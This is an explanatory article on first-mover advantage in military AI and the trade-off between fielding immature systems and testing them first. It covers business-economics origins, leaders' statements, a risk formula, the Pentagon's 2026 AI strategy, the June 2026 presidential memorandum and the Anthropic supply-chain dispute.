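# First-mover advantage in AI and the fielding of immature military systems

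## First-mover advantage, and the choice between fielding now and testing first

First-mover advantage is a gain that goes to whoever develops or fields a technology first and that lasts even after others have it. Many state leaders expect such a gain from artificial intelligence (AI). This expectation matters for military policy because it makes waiting seem like a disadvantage. Armed forces that test a new system for another year may learn how it fails, but they spend that year without it, while a rival may already have its own version in service.

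Fielding a system means giving it to forces for use in real operations, rather than for development or trials. Test and evaluation checks, before and after fielding, whether a system does what it should and is safe. For AI, military writers often call this TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). An immature system enters service before anyone knows how often, and in what conditions, it fails. The term describes how much people know about the system, so an immature system may still turn out to work well.

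Opinion divides roughly three ways. Advocates of early fielding hold that delay is more dangerous than fielding immature systems, a view that underlies the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Critics of racing argue that haste puts unready systems into service and makes every state less safe, including the one in the lead. Sceptics doubt that being first gains a state much, because technology spreads between countries and through the organisations within each country. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has studied this process, known as diffusion, for military technologies.

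### The idea in business economics

The term "first-mover advantage" comes from the study of firms. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery popularised it in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), a review of existing research that identified three sources of gain. A pioneer can hold a technological lead through patents or production experience. It can secure scarce resources before rivals arrive. It can also benefit from switching costs, the money and trouble buyers face when they leave the first product for a later one. *First mover advantage* (Lieberman, 2010), an encyclopedia entry, added network effects, which arise when buyers want the product that others already use.

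For a state, a technological lead would mean better models and weapons, and the know-how that comes from using them. A rival's army will not respect patents, so the leader has to rely on secrecy, export controls and faster learning. Lieberman warns in his entry that firms struggle to keep a technological lead where progress is rapid, because rivals get more chances to leapfrog the pioneer. This applies directly to AI, though a lead would be easier to keep if it reinforced itself, for instance if the leading country used its AI to speed up its own AI research.

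The scarce resources would be advanced chips, electricity, data centres and the few people who can build the best systems. Lieberman judged that seizing resources early seldom gives firms a large advantage. Chips might be an exception, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

Switching costs discourage allies and customers from changing supplier. A government that has trained its forces on one country's software, and connected its sensors to it, would pay heavily to switch. Network effects also discourage switching when many countries adopt one standard. Neither effect constrains an enemy, because it never bought the system. Both can bring the leading state income, influence and allies whose equipment works with its own, but a lead in combat has to come mainly from better technology or from resources that the enemy cannot get.

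Later research on firms gave little support to the simple advice to be first. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs and Business Researchers* traces the reversal. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and dropped out of view, so many of the "pioneers" in researchers' samples were actually followers. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that going first lowered long-term profits on average. European mobile operators that pioneered second-generation networks lost their edge in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lieberman himself concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he accepts that being first is an advantage in some circumstances.

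Followers do well partly because they can see which design customers settle on and skip the pioneers' failed experiments. States can learn in a similar way by watching other people's wars or by spying. But a short lead can matter more in war than in business. A firm that trails for two years may win back the sales it loses, but a state that loses a war in those two years may never get the chance to recover. Some who urge speed have in mind a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that its holder could defeat or coerce every rival with acceptable losses. Such a lead would not have to last long if its holder used it. The business record is therefore a reason to doubt that leads last, but a weaker reason to think that temporary leads are harmless.

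### Developing first, fielding first, striking first

Talk of "winning the AI race" tends to run together three different things.

Developing first means building a capability before anyone else does. The contest is mostly over frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Some see it as a contest over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Companies do most of the development, and a country can lead in it while its soldiers use older software.

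Fielding first means being the first to give forces the capability for use in operations. Prototyping, production, training and testing come between development and fielding, and armed forces often take longer over them than companies do. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that militaries lag the private sector in adopting many current technologies, including information technology. Only a race to field takes time directly out of military testing, because a government could spend heavily to develop first and still test each weapon for as long as its engineers ask.

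Two countries that field identical weapons on the same day may each still gain from striking first, if a surprise attack would destroy much of the other's force. A state with a large technological lead may see no reason to attack at all. But its first-mover advantage can give a lagging rival a motive for war, if the rival expects the gap to widen and its own chances to worsen every year.

### What leaders have said

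On 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students, speaking of artificial intelligence, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) quotes the remark from the state-funded outlet RT, and Horowitz's article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opens with it. According to CGTN's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule the world*, Putin also said that day that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its knowledge.

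China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had already used the economists' term in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, released on 20 July 2017. The opening lines, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), give one purpose as "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI". The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with national defence among the uses. The drafters conceded that China still lagged developed countries in high-end chips, core algorithms and basic theory, so the advantage was one they hoped to create. They justified the urgency by pointing to the "major developed countries" that were trying to seize the initiative. They also asked for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable".

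The American statements of 2025 are blunter. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July, says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". The government's web page for the plan has "security" in place of "military". Breaking Defense described the plan's framing as winner-take-all, and Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race against China* (2025) listed faster military adoption among its aims. The plan gives a mechanism, which Putin did not. It is close to Lieberman's network effects, in that a large base of users fixes the standard. This supports exporting American AI more than it supports shortening a weapons test.

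Three months earlier, on 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping had spoken to a study session of the Politburo, the top leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. How far he claimed a first-mover advantage depends on the translation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates him as describing what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI" (*At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). China Daily (2025) has "gain a head start and secure a competitive edge in AI". The phrase "first-mover advantage" appears in the newspaper's subheading to Cao's report, *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (2025), not in a quotation. In the same speech Xi warned of "unprecedented risks" and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

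Chinese statements from 2026 are just as mixed. In January, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" but cautioned provincial governments against reckless spending on it, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). The five-year plan of March 2026, quoted by GDN Online, pledges to "seize the commanding heights of science and technological development". Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) described technological dominance as a core national security goal of the plan. Nishanth P's *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (2026) reported that the military part of the plan gives priority to the army's move towards AI and autonomous systems. In July, Xi told an international audience that AI must always remain under human control. ECNS's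 *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that he urged countries not to overstretch the idea of national security in AI.

These are public statements, and each speaker had an audience to persuade: students, officials, voters or foreign governments. They are good evidence that the belief is common among the three states' leaders, or at least that leaders find it useful to express. But most of the statements concern research, industry and standards, and no speaker in the passages quoted tells a commander to cut a test short.

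### Arms race or security dilemma

A number of scholars reject "arms race", the usual name for this competition. Scharre objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, which people use across the whole economy, like electricity, rather than in one product or weapon. Countries may well be racing to adopt it, and he expects early adopters to gain, as the early industrialisers did in the nineteenth century. But he thinks the larger gains will probably come from productivity and growth rather than from arms.

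Scharre then applied a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who described an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals at once, driven by the rivalry itself. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Scharre compared this with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on AI-related defence research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of over $700 billion.

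That figure is too old to show what the Pentagon spends in 2026, but it does show how high Wallace's threshold for an arms race is. To lift growth in a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 per cent in a single year, AI would have had to add $35 billion, seven times everything Bloomberg Government counted. Scharre admits that the count itself is unreliable, because AI is a component of many systems and nobody can tally it like ships or missiles. Other scholars set a different threshold, or none. The conclusion that there is no arms race therefore depends on the definition and the year.

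Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe and lead them to respond. The best-known statement of the idea is Robert Jervis's, from 1978. A security dilemma requires no surge in spending, and it can arise between states that want only to defend themselves. The international relations theorist Charles Glaser added that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. But if the rival matches the step, both states may have spent money for nothing, or both may face a worse kind of war. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French work on gas helped to spur Germany's own programme, and both sides suffered more without either making a great military gain.

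With AI, the worry is often about speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if a competitor handed decisions to machines that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. If a state responds by automating its own decisions, its competitor faces the same problem.

Calling the competition a security dilemma rather than an arms race shifts attention from limiting the number of weapons to sharing information, which can ease each side's fears about the other. Confidence-building measures such as notifications and hotlines stop short of a treaty but lower the risk that rivals misread each other. Scharre also advises officials to drop the phrase "arms race" because it may tempt other states to skimp on testing.

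### Why AI is hard to test

Engineers can test a conventional weapon at a limited number of points and infer how it will perform between them. If a shell flies as predicted at 20 and 30 degrees of elevation, they can use physics to calculate how it will fly at 25. They cannot rely on this method for systems that learn from data, because the software extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules written by its developers, and those patterns may fail on anything unlike the examples. A program that learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs may do very well on more summer photographs and badly in snow, while reporting the same high confidence in both. Testers would have to anticipate snow and every other condition the system might meet in war.

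Updates also make testing harder, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Retraining a model to fix one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere, so each new version needs at least some retesting. If a test programme takes a year and developers replace the model every few months, the version under test will be out of use by the time testers approve it.

Testing also has to account for opponents, who, unlike bad weather, search for a system's weak points, using decoys, camouflage, false signals or corrupted training data. A system that fails once in a thousand ordinary cases may fail nearly every time against someone who has found the case that breaks it, and the failure rate from ordinary trials does not predict this. Tests should also include the people who use the system, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to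 doubt it.

Even a simple reliability claim takes a great deal of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The result applies to war only if the trials resemble wartime conditions.

Official reviewers in the United States were pessimistic. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2017 that deep neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, were "immature" in reliability, validation and resistance to attack. The RAND Corporation found in 2019 that the Department of Defense's procedures were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, concluded that the department would need an entirely new type of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).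 Scharre cited these judgments in 2021, and AI has improved enormously since, but higher average performance does not remove the causes of these problems. The software still learns from examples, developers still replace it often, and enemies still look for its faults. As failures become rarer, it also takes more trials to measure them.

### The claim and the choice

The claim that competition makes military AI dangerous has five parts: leaders believe that being first brings a lasting advantage, this belief creates urgency, urgency shortens testing, shortened testing puts unready systems into service, and those systems harm the security of the state that fielded them or of others. Evidence for one part does little to support the next. Putin's remark, for example, is relevant only to what leaders believe. An army may feel great urgency and still test thoroughly, since soldiers have strong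 reasons to want equipment that works. A programme may also skip tests to meet a budget deadline rather than to beat a rival.

Even if every link holds, early fielding could be the right decision, because waiting also has risks. A simple illustrative formula, with invented numbers, compares the risks of waiting with those of fielding early. Let q be the chance that forces will need the capability during the testing period, and L the loss they suffer if they lack it. Let f₀ be the chance of a serious failure without testing, f₁ the chance with testing, and D the damage from such a failure.

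A state that tests first expects to lose qL from the gap in its forces, plus f₁D from failures that slip through. A state that fields now expects to lose f₀D from failures. It also loses qf₀L, because a system that fails when forces need it is no better than a missing one. Fielding now is the better choice when its total is smaller, which rearranges to:

**q(1 − f₀)L > (f₀ − f₁)D**

The left side is the gain from fielding early, and the right side is the loss from skipping the tests. If L = 100, f₀ = 0.30, f₁ = 0.05 and D = 20, the right side is 5, and the two sides are equal when q is about 0.07. The table shows the results for q above and below that value, and how the answer changes when one of the other numbers does.

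| Assumption | Gain from fielding now | Cost of skipping tests | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.05 | 3.5 | 5 | Test first |
| q = 0.10 | 7 | 5 | Field now |
| q = 0.10, L falls to 50 | 3.5 | 5 | Test first |
| q = 0.10, f₀ rises to 0.40 | 6 | 7 | Test first |
| q = 0.10, D rises to 40 | 7 | 10 | Test first |

Raising q, the estimated chance of war, from 5 to 10 per cent reverses the decision, and no intelligence service can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Two honest officials with the same test data could therefore reach opposite decisions about whether to field the system now or test it first.

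Advocates of early fielding assign high values to q and L. Some also think that forces learn more from using a system than from testing it, which would reduce f₀ − f₁. Critics of racing think that f₀ − f₁ and D are larger than officials admit. They add that part of D falls on other countries, through an accident or an unintended escalation, and that a government counting only its own losses will omit it. Sceptics of the advantage question L, because a late state that can catch up quickly loses little by waiting. Firm believers in lasting advantage would reply that a rival's lead causes losses whether or not a war comes during the testing period. For those losses q is close to 1, and with the other numbers unchanged the left side rises to 70.

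The term f₀ is the failure rate of an untested system, so a government that skips the tests has to guess a value it needs to judge whether skipping them is wise. In the table, an error of ten percentage points in that guess is enough to change that judgment.

The value of q can also change, because it depends partly on the rival. If one state fields a new system early, its rival may raise its own estimate of q from 0.05 to 0.10 and decide to field early too, even though its own technology has not changed. The first state then has a reason to raise its estimate.

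## The case for fielding AI early

Advocates of early fielding think officials worry too much about systems that fail and too little about systems that arrive late. In a speech on 7 November 2025, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said the department was willing to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Inside Defense's *Hegseth warns defense companies to get on board with major acquisition transformation*. Acquisition risk is the chance that the department buys something disappointing, and operational risk is the chance that troops fight without equipment they need.

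### The cost of delay

*Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, by Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn, defends this trade from outside government. When the United States had an uncontested technological edge, they write, the main dangers in buying weapons were overspending and moving too fast for the services to keep up. They think the danger of falling behind is now far greater, because China is rapidly producing missiles, ships and drones that in some cases appear to match or surpass American ones. They agree with Hegseth that programmes stuck in endless testing "are of no use to troops in harm's way".

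They also doubted that the slow process makes systems as reliable as it is meant to. Systems that have been through it often contain errors or need more work from the supplier, and the F-35 combat aircraft still had production and software problems. The failure rate after testing, f₁ in the formula above, may therefore be higher than defenders of the process assume, in which case a state gives up less by shortening it. Hegseth said that an 85 per cent solution in the hands of troops today is "infinitely better than an unachievable 100 percent solution". He was comparing it only with a solution that can't be achieved. If six more months of tests would bring the system to 95 per cent, waiting might be worth it.

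The argument from deterrence is similar. A rival deciding whether to attack this year can ignore a weapon that will leave testing next year, so only forces already in service deter it. In an opinion article on Fox News, a defence contractor urged the United States to "maintain peace and stability through our speed" and said that a split second of advantage can decide a battle. The contractor sells military technology and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

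Defence against drones shows most clearly why delay is dangerous. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A base without an approved defence is exposed every day. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials will grant interim or time-limited approval where tests point to low or manageable risk, while the longer paperwork continues. Under this version of the argument, some testing still happens before a system is used, and the rest happens during use.

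### Models that change faster than procurement

Software needs a formal security approval, called an authority to operate, before it can run on a Pentagon network. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said these approvals can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). If developers replace their models every six months, a model that waits 18 months is three generations old when soldiers first use it. Stanley said other contracting methods had already cut vendor selection "from months to single-digit days", so approval now takes up a larger share of the delay.

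Aircraft carriers serve for decades, so a process designed for them can spend years on tests and still leave most of the ship's life for use. With an AI model, the same process may last as long as the model is worth having. In September 2026 Stanley went further, calling the way the department has always done things "the most risky course of action", according to MeriTalk's *DOD’s AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers*.

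An old model can still be a good choice if it does the job and testers know its faults, because a newer model with a higher average score may fail in ways nobody has discovered. The argument from obsolescence is strongest where capability rises quickly and the newer model is also more reliable at the task.

### Learning by using

Advocates respond to calls for more testing first by arguing that early fielding is itself a form of testing, and a better one, because it takes place under real conditions with real users. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy that describes a cycle of "putting AI capabilities in operators' hands, gathering feedback within days not years", and then pushing out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Hegseth had already told companies in November that his department would buy the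 85 per cent solution and improve it with them over time.

Fielding AI early addresses the difficulties of testing it, since soldiers who use a system will come across conditions that no tester thought of. Real opponents are also more inventive than a team of testers playing the enemy.

Wide use also produces far more trials than testing does. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses would have about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 3,000 uses. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, has up to two million users a week, according to MeriTalk. If two million users each used the portal once in a week, the fault would occur about 20 times.

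In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, invited foreign companies to send their weapons for Ukrainian units to try at the front. The units report back on how each product performed. For a country already at war, a weapon that works half the time may be much better than none.

### Rivals that will not wait

In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, US intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. Reporting on the assessment, The Cipher Brief cited estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by roughly three to seven months. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that once models are "good enough", the advantage moves to whoever deploys faster and connects AI better to data and command systems. On this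 view, a short lead in models makes early fielding more urgent, because a rival can soon build comparable models and may put them to use faster.

Other governments also cite urgency. China's defence white paper of July 2019 warned of "technology surprise" and of a growing technological gap that threatened the country's military security. The United Kingdom's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made a shift towards autonomy and AI an immediate priority. The review also proposed time limits for awarding contracts: two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology.

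China argued for speed because it was behind, while Hegseth's strategy argues for it because the United States must "build on its lead". Because this belief justifies haste from either position, a rival's restraint cannot easily change it, as the security dilemma would predict. But neither the white paper nor the British time limits call for skipping safety tests, and a government that signs a contract in three months can still test the product for a year.

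On 23 September 2026, hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States, Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development. He conceded that any new technology carries risks but said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". MeriTalk and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) both quote the remark. Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had written that developers must improve their models more slowly. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause.

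"Disarmament" is a poor description of either proposal. Amodei was writing about developing new models, and slowing that work would not remove any weapon already in service. Sanders's negotiated pause would not be unilateral. Stanley's objection applies to a state that slows down alone while its rival continues, and a long test delay can put a state in that position if the rival fields an equivalent system in the meantime.

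### A sudden decisive capability

A single breakthrough might matter more than any number of gradual improvements. Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, raised this possibility in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 March 2025. He said that artificial general intelligence "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" through the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon" (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). His example was a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that one attack would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack.

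Such a weapon would raise L, the loss from lacking a capability, far above the values used earlier. If L were 1,000 instead of 100 and the failure figures stayed the same, a q of only 0.01 would give a gain of 7 from fielding early, against a loss of 5 from skipping the tests. A small chance of a very large loss can therefore justify haste, so the "might" in Mitre's testimony matters a great deal. He did not estimate how likely the weapon is, and he said the opinions were his own, not RAND's.

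But in the same testimony, Mitre cited the history of military innovation as evidence that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to a breakthrough. He also warned that states may act on what they believe about a rival's AGI, so a mistaken belief in a first-mover advantage could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

An attacker also could not field a weak first version of a wonder weapon and improve it from experience. The weapon's value lies in a single surprise attack, after which the enemy would fix the weaknesses it exploited or retaliate. The attacker would need to know beforehand that the weapon worked, so the argument for a wonder weapon supports fast development together with very thorough testing in secret.

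### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth signed the strategy on 9 January 2026. It was one of three memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and he presented the new agenda in a speech three days later. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and starts seven pace-setting projects. One develops new ways of fighting with AI, and another gives commercial models to three million staff. A third builds AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Each project has a single leader, reports monthly and must give users a first demonstration within six months.

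Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to treat military AI as a race for the foreseeable future. He asked it to assume that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers and users intend. Hegseth thus decided in advance a comparison that a commander would otherwise make case by case. He gave no evidence for the ranking and set no limit on how imperfect alignment may be. He also did not distinguish between a program that drafts memos and one that proposes targets, although the damage from failure, D, is far greater for the second.

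He then ordered metrics of "deployment velocity" for all seven projects. Other metrics cover how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and these are to be the main basis for deciding which projects keep their funding. The strategy does not require a count of errors or accidents. A serious failure might show up in the mission metrics, but project leaders have a direct incentive to deploy quickly and none to look for faults.

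Hegseth's next directive deals with obsolete software. He wanted arrangements with suppliers that would give forces the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Thirty days is enough to run many automated tests, especially if the supplier gives access before release, but it leaves little time for trials with soldiers in an exercise. The next update may also arrive before the forces have drawn lessons from the last one.

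Hegseth listed test and evaluation, along with contracting, hiring, data sharing and authorities to operate, as "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. Officials must judge these matters "as if we were at war". Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in his January speech that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, and that "we are blowing up these barriers". Hegseth's list includes testing only as a source of delay, though testing also uncovers operational risks.

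A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for an immediate decision. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the board and also receives the monthly speed figures. He has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The official responsible for speed therefore also controls the waivers, and the strategy gives no independent tester a vote.

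Other directives apply the same pressure. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Exercises that make no serious use of AI face a funding review. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use", because Hegseth wanted models without suppliers' limits on lawful military applications.

The strategy leaves in force the testing requirements that Congress has written into law, because the board cannot waive them. How much protection this offers depends on how much testing is required by statute rather than by the department's own rules. Hegseth also ordered criteria for "robust experimentation" and faster development of simulations, both of which could improve testing.

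Other rules remain strict. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, software teams are to treat AI-written code as unverified and give it the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The strategy is evidence of what the leadership wanted, not of how programmes carried it out.

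### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Five months later, Trump gave orders to all the national security agencies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, gives the date as 6 June, but a copy of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is dated 5 June. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, also say he signed it on 5 June.

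In the memorandum, Trump orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". He also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House text defines all four terms. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. A system is steerable if its internal behaviour can be shaped towards a set of objectives, which comes close to alignment. It is controllable if people can monitor and correct it.

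Agencies must assure these systems through testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Trump gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for such tests, and asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. He also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. Senator Joni Ernst said in May that AI-driven targeting was being combined with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

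Commentators disagreed about how much the memorandum changed and in which direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compared it with the Biden-era memorandum it replaced and described a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting adoption first. Klare compared it instead with Trump's own earlier directives and saw a turn toward more caution. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also compared it with the Biden-era memorandum but found more continuity than change.

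For early fielding, the main difference from January is that Trump asks for both speed and assurance without ranking one above the other. He ordered the Pentagon to bring its policies into line with the memorandum but did not expressly withdraw Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment. An official who has to choose between meeting a deployment date and finishing a test can find support for either decision.

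The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Observers largely saw these requirements as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

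Anthropic had refused to drop two contract terms barring the use of its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes". On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes to exclude its products from defence contracts. A federal court in California struck down one designation on 27 August. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September and traced it to the contract term Anthropic had refused. Anthropic has challenged that two-to-one decision, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November.

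The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the appeals court found this concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). An unexpected refusal is a type of failure, so the Pentagon's argument also supports testing models before forces rely on them.

The clause on suppliers could help testers, because a company that needs approval for changes cannot quietly replace the version they examined. It could also slow an urgent repair, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault is not allowed to switch the system off on its own and has to persuade an official to act.

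### When learning by use works

A force can learn from a failure in the field only if someone notices it, someone reports it, and the force survives it. Suppose users notice half of all failures and report a fifth of those they notice. Developers will then receive their first report after an average of ten failures (1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 10). A lower failure rate spreads the ten over a longer period but does not reduce their number. Losing ten drones to get a flaw corrected may be acceptable, but striking friendly troops ten times is not.

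Users easily notice when a drone crashes, but they may never learn that an intelligence summary left out the most important report or that software misidentified a building as a target. Automation bias makes such errors harder to catch. An enemy who finds a weakness may also wait for a major battle to exploit it, in which case months of trouble-free use would give false confidence.

Whether people report failures depends on their incentives. When funding follows usage, a unit that stops using a faulty system lowers the figures that justify its funding. The counter-drone rules of September 2026 require an official who rejects a request to give a signed explanation, but ExecutiveGov's summary mentions no such requirement for an official who approves one. Trump's memorandum defines "AI incident response", but the public text doesn't use the term again or set up a system for reporting failures.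 Classified reporting channels may exist, and a classified annex was due within 90 days.

Users also need to know who is responsible for a system. By November 2026, the Pentagon's AI office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office and had removed most of its leadership from its website. Its spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. This makes outside checks harder, though it does not prove that soldiers lack a way to report faults. Stanley offered some evidence of openness in September, when he told an audience that the United States had made costly mistakes with AI and was warning its allies against them, though he mentioned only losses of time and money.

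Even a reported failure may yield few lessons if the model changes every month, since each update can bring new faults. Dumbacher and colleagues, who support faster buying, warned that the reforms will fail if they undermine the testing that shows whether new capabilities work.

The learning argument is therefore strongest for cheap, frequently used systems whose failures are obvious and do limited harm, such as many small drones and much office software. It is weakest for systems that matter only in a rare crisis, such as missile warning, because soldiers get almost no practice under real conditions and the first serious error may be irreversible. Hegseth's January ranking of the risks applies equally to both kinds of system.

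## The case that racing puts unready systems into service

Hegseth told officials to assume that moving too slowly was the greater risk, but critics of racing had argued the opposite years before he took office. Scharre wrote in *Killer Apps* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019) that countries should worry less about a rival's lead in AI than about the belief that they are racing, because that belief would push all of them to deploy unsafe systems. He feared that countries trying to win would endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

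If two governments each wrongly believe that the other is about to field a new weapon, both will hurry, and both may end up with systems that nobody has tested properly. In the Second World War, American scientists worked in fear of a German atomic bomb, though Germany was nowhere near building one.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, reached a related conclusion a year earlier in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, where Scharre also works. Danzig accepted the American military's reasons for seeking technological superiority but warned that "superiority is not synonymous with security". A stronger force may deter attacks, but it can't deter accidents, because nobody intends them. He expected complex and opaque new technologies to bring accidents, sabotage and effects that nobody had designed. He also expected other states to copy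 American innovations quickly and spend less on making them safe.

Scharre's and Danzig's arguments point to different remedies. The danger Scharre describes comes from haste, so better testing would reduce it. Danzig expected accidents even without a race, and he doubted that anyone could reliably estimate the risk or that keeping "humans in the loop" would help much. In the notation used earlier, Scharre wants to lower the failure rate from f₀ to f₁. Danzig's forecast implies that f₁ will stay uncomfortably high, which makes it more important to reduce D, the damage from each failure. He recommended designing systems to limit damage and recover quickly, and planning how to cope with accidents. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents control their own systems, because a computer virus that escapes abroad could harm Americans too.

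Neither Scharre nor Stanley asked the United States to give up military AI. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre wrote that admitting the risks of competition does not require giving up military AI, just as admitting the risks of nuclear weapons does not require "unilateral disarmament". Stanley used the same phrase in 2026 to reject calls for a slowdown.

### Guessing at a rival's progress

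*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) described how AI might produce a new security dilemma. Meserole's editor, Daniel Byman, wrote that governments know AI will change war but not how, and that each fears others will gain the upper hand. Planners therefore have to guess both how far a rival has got and how much the technology will matter once it works. Satellites can photograph a shipyard, but an army can install a new AI model on its old drones without changing how they look. Planners tend to assume the worst, because underestimating a rival may lose them a war, while overestimating it may only waste money.

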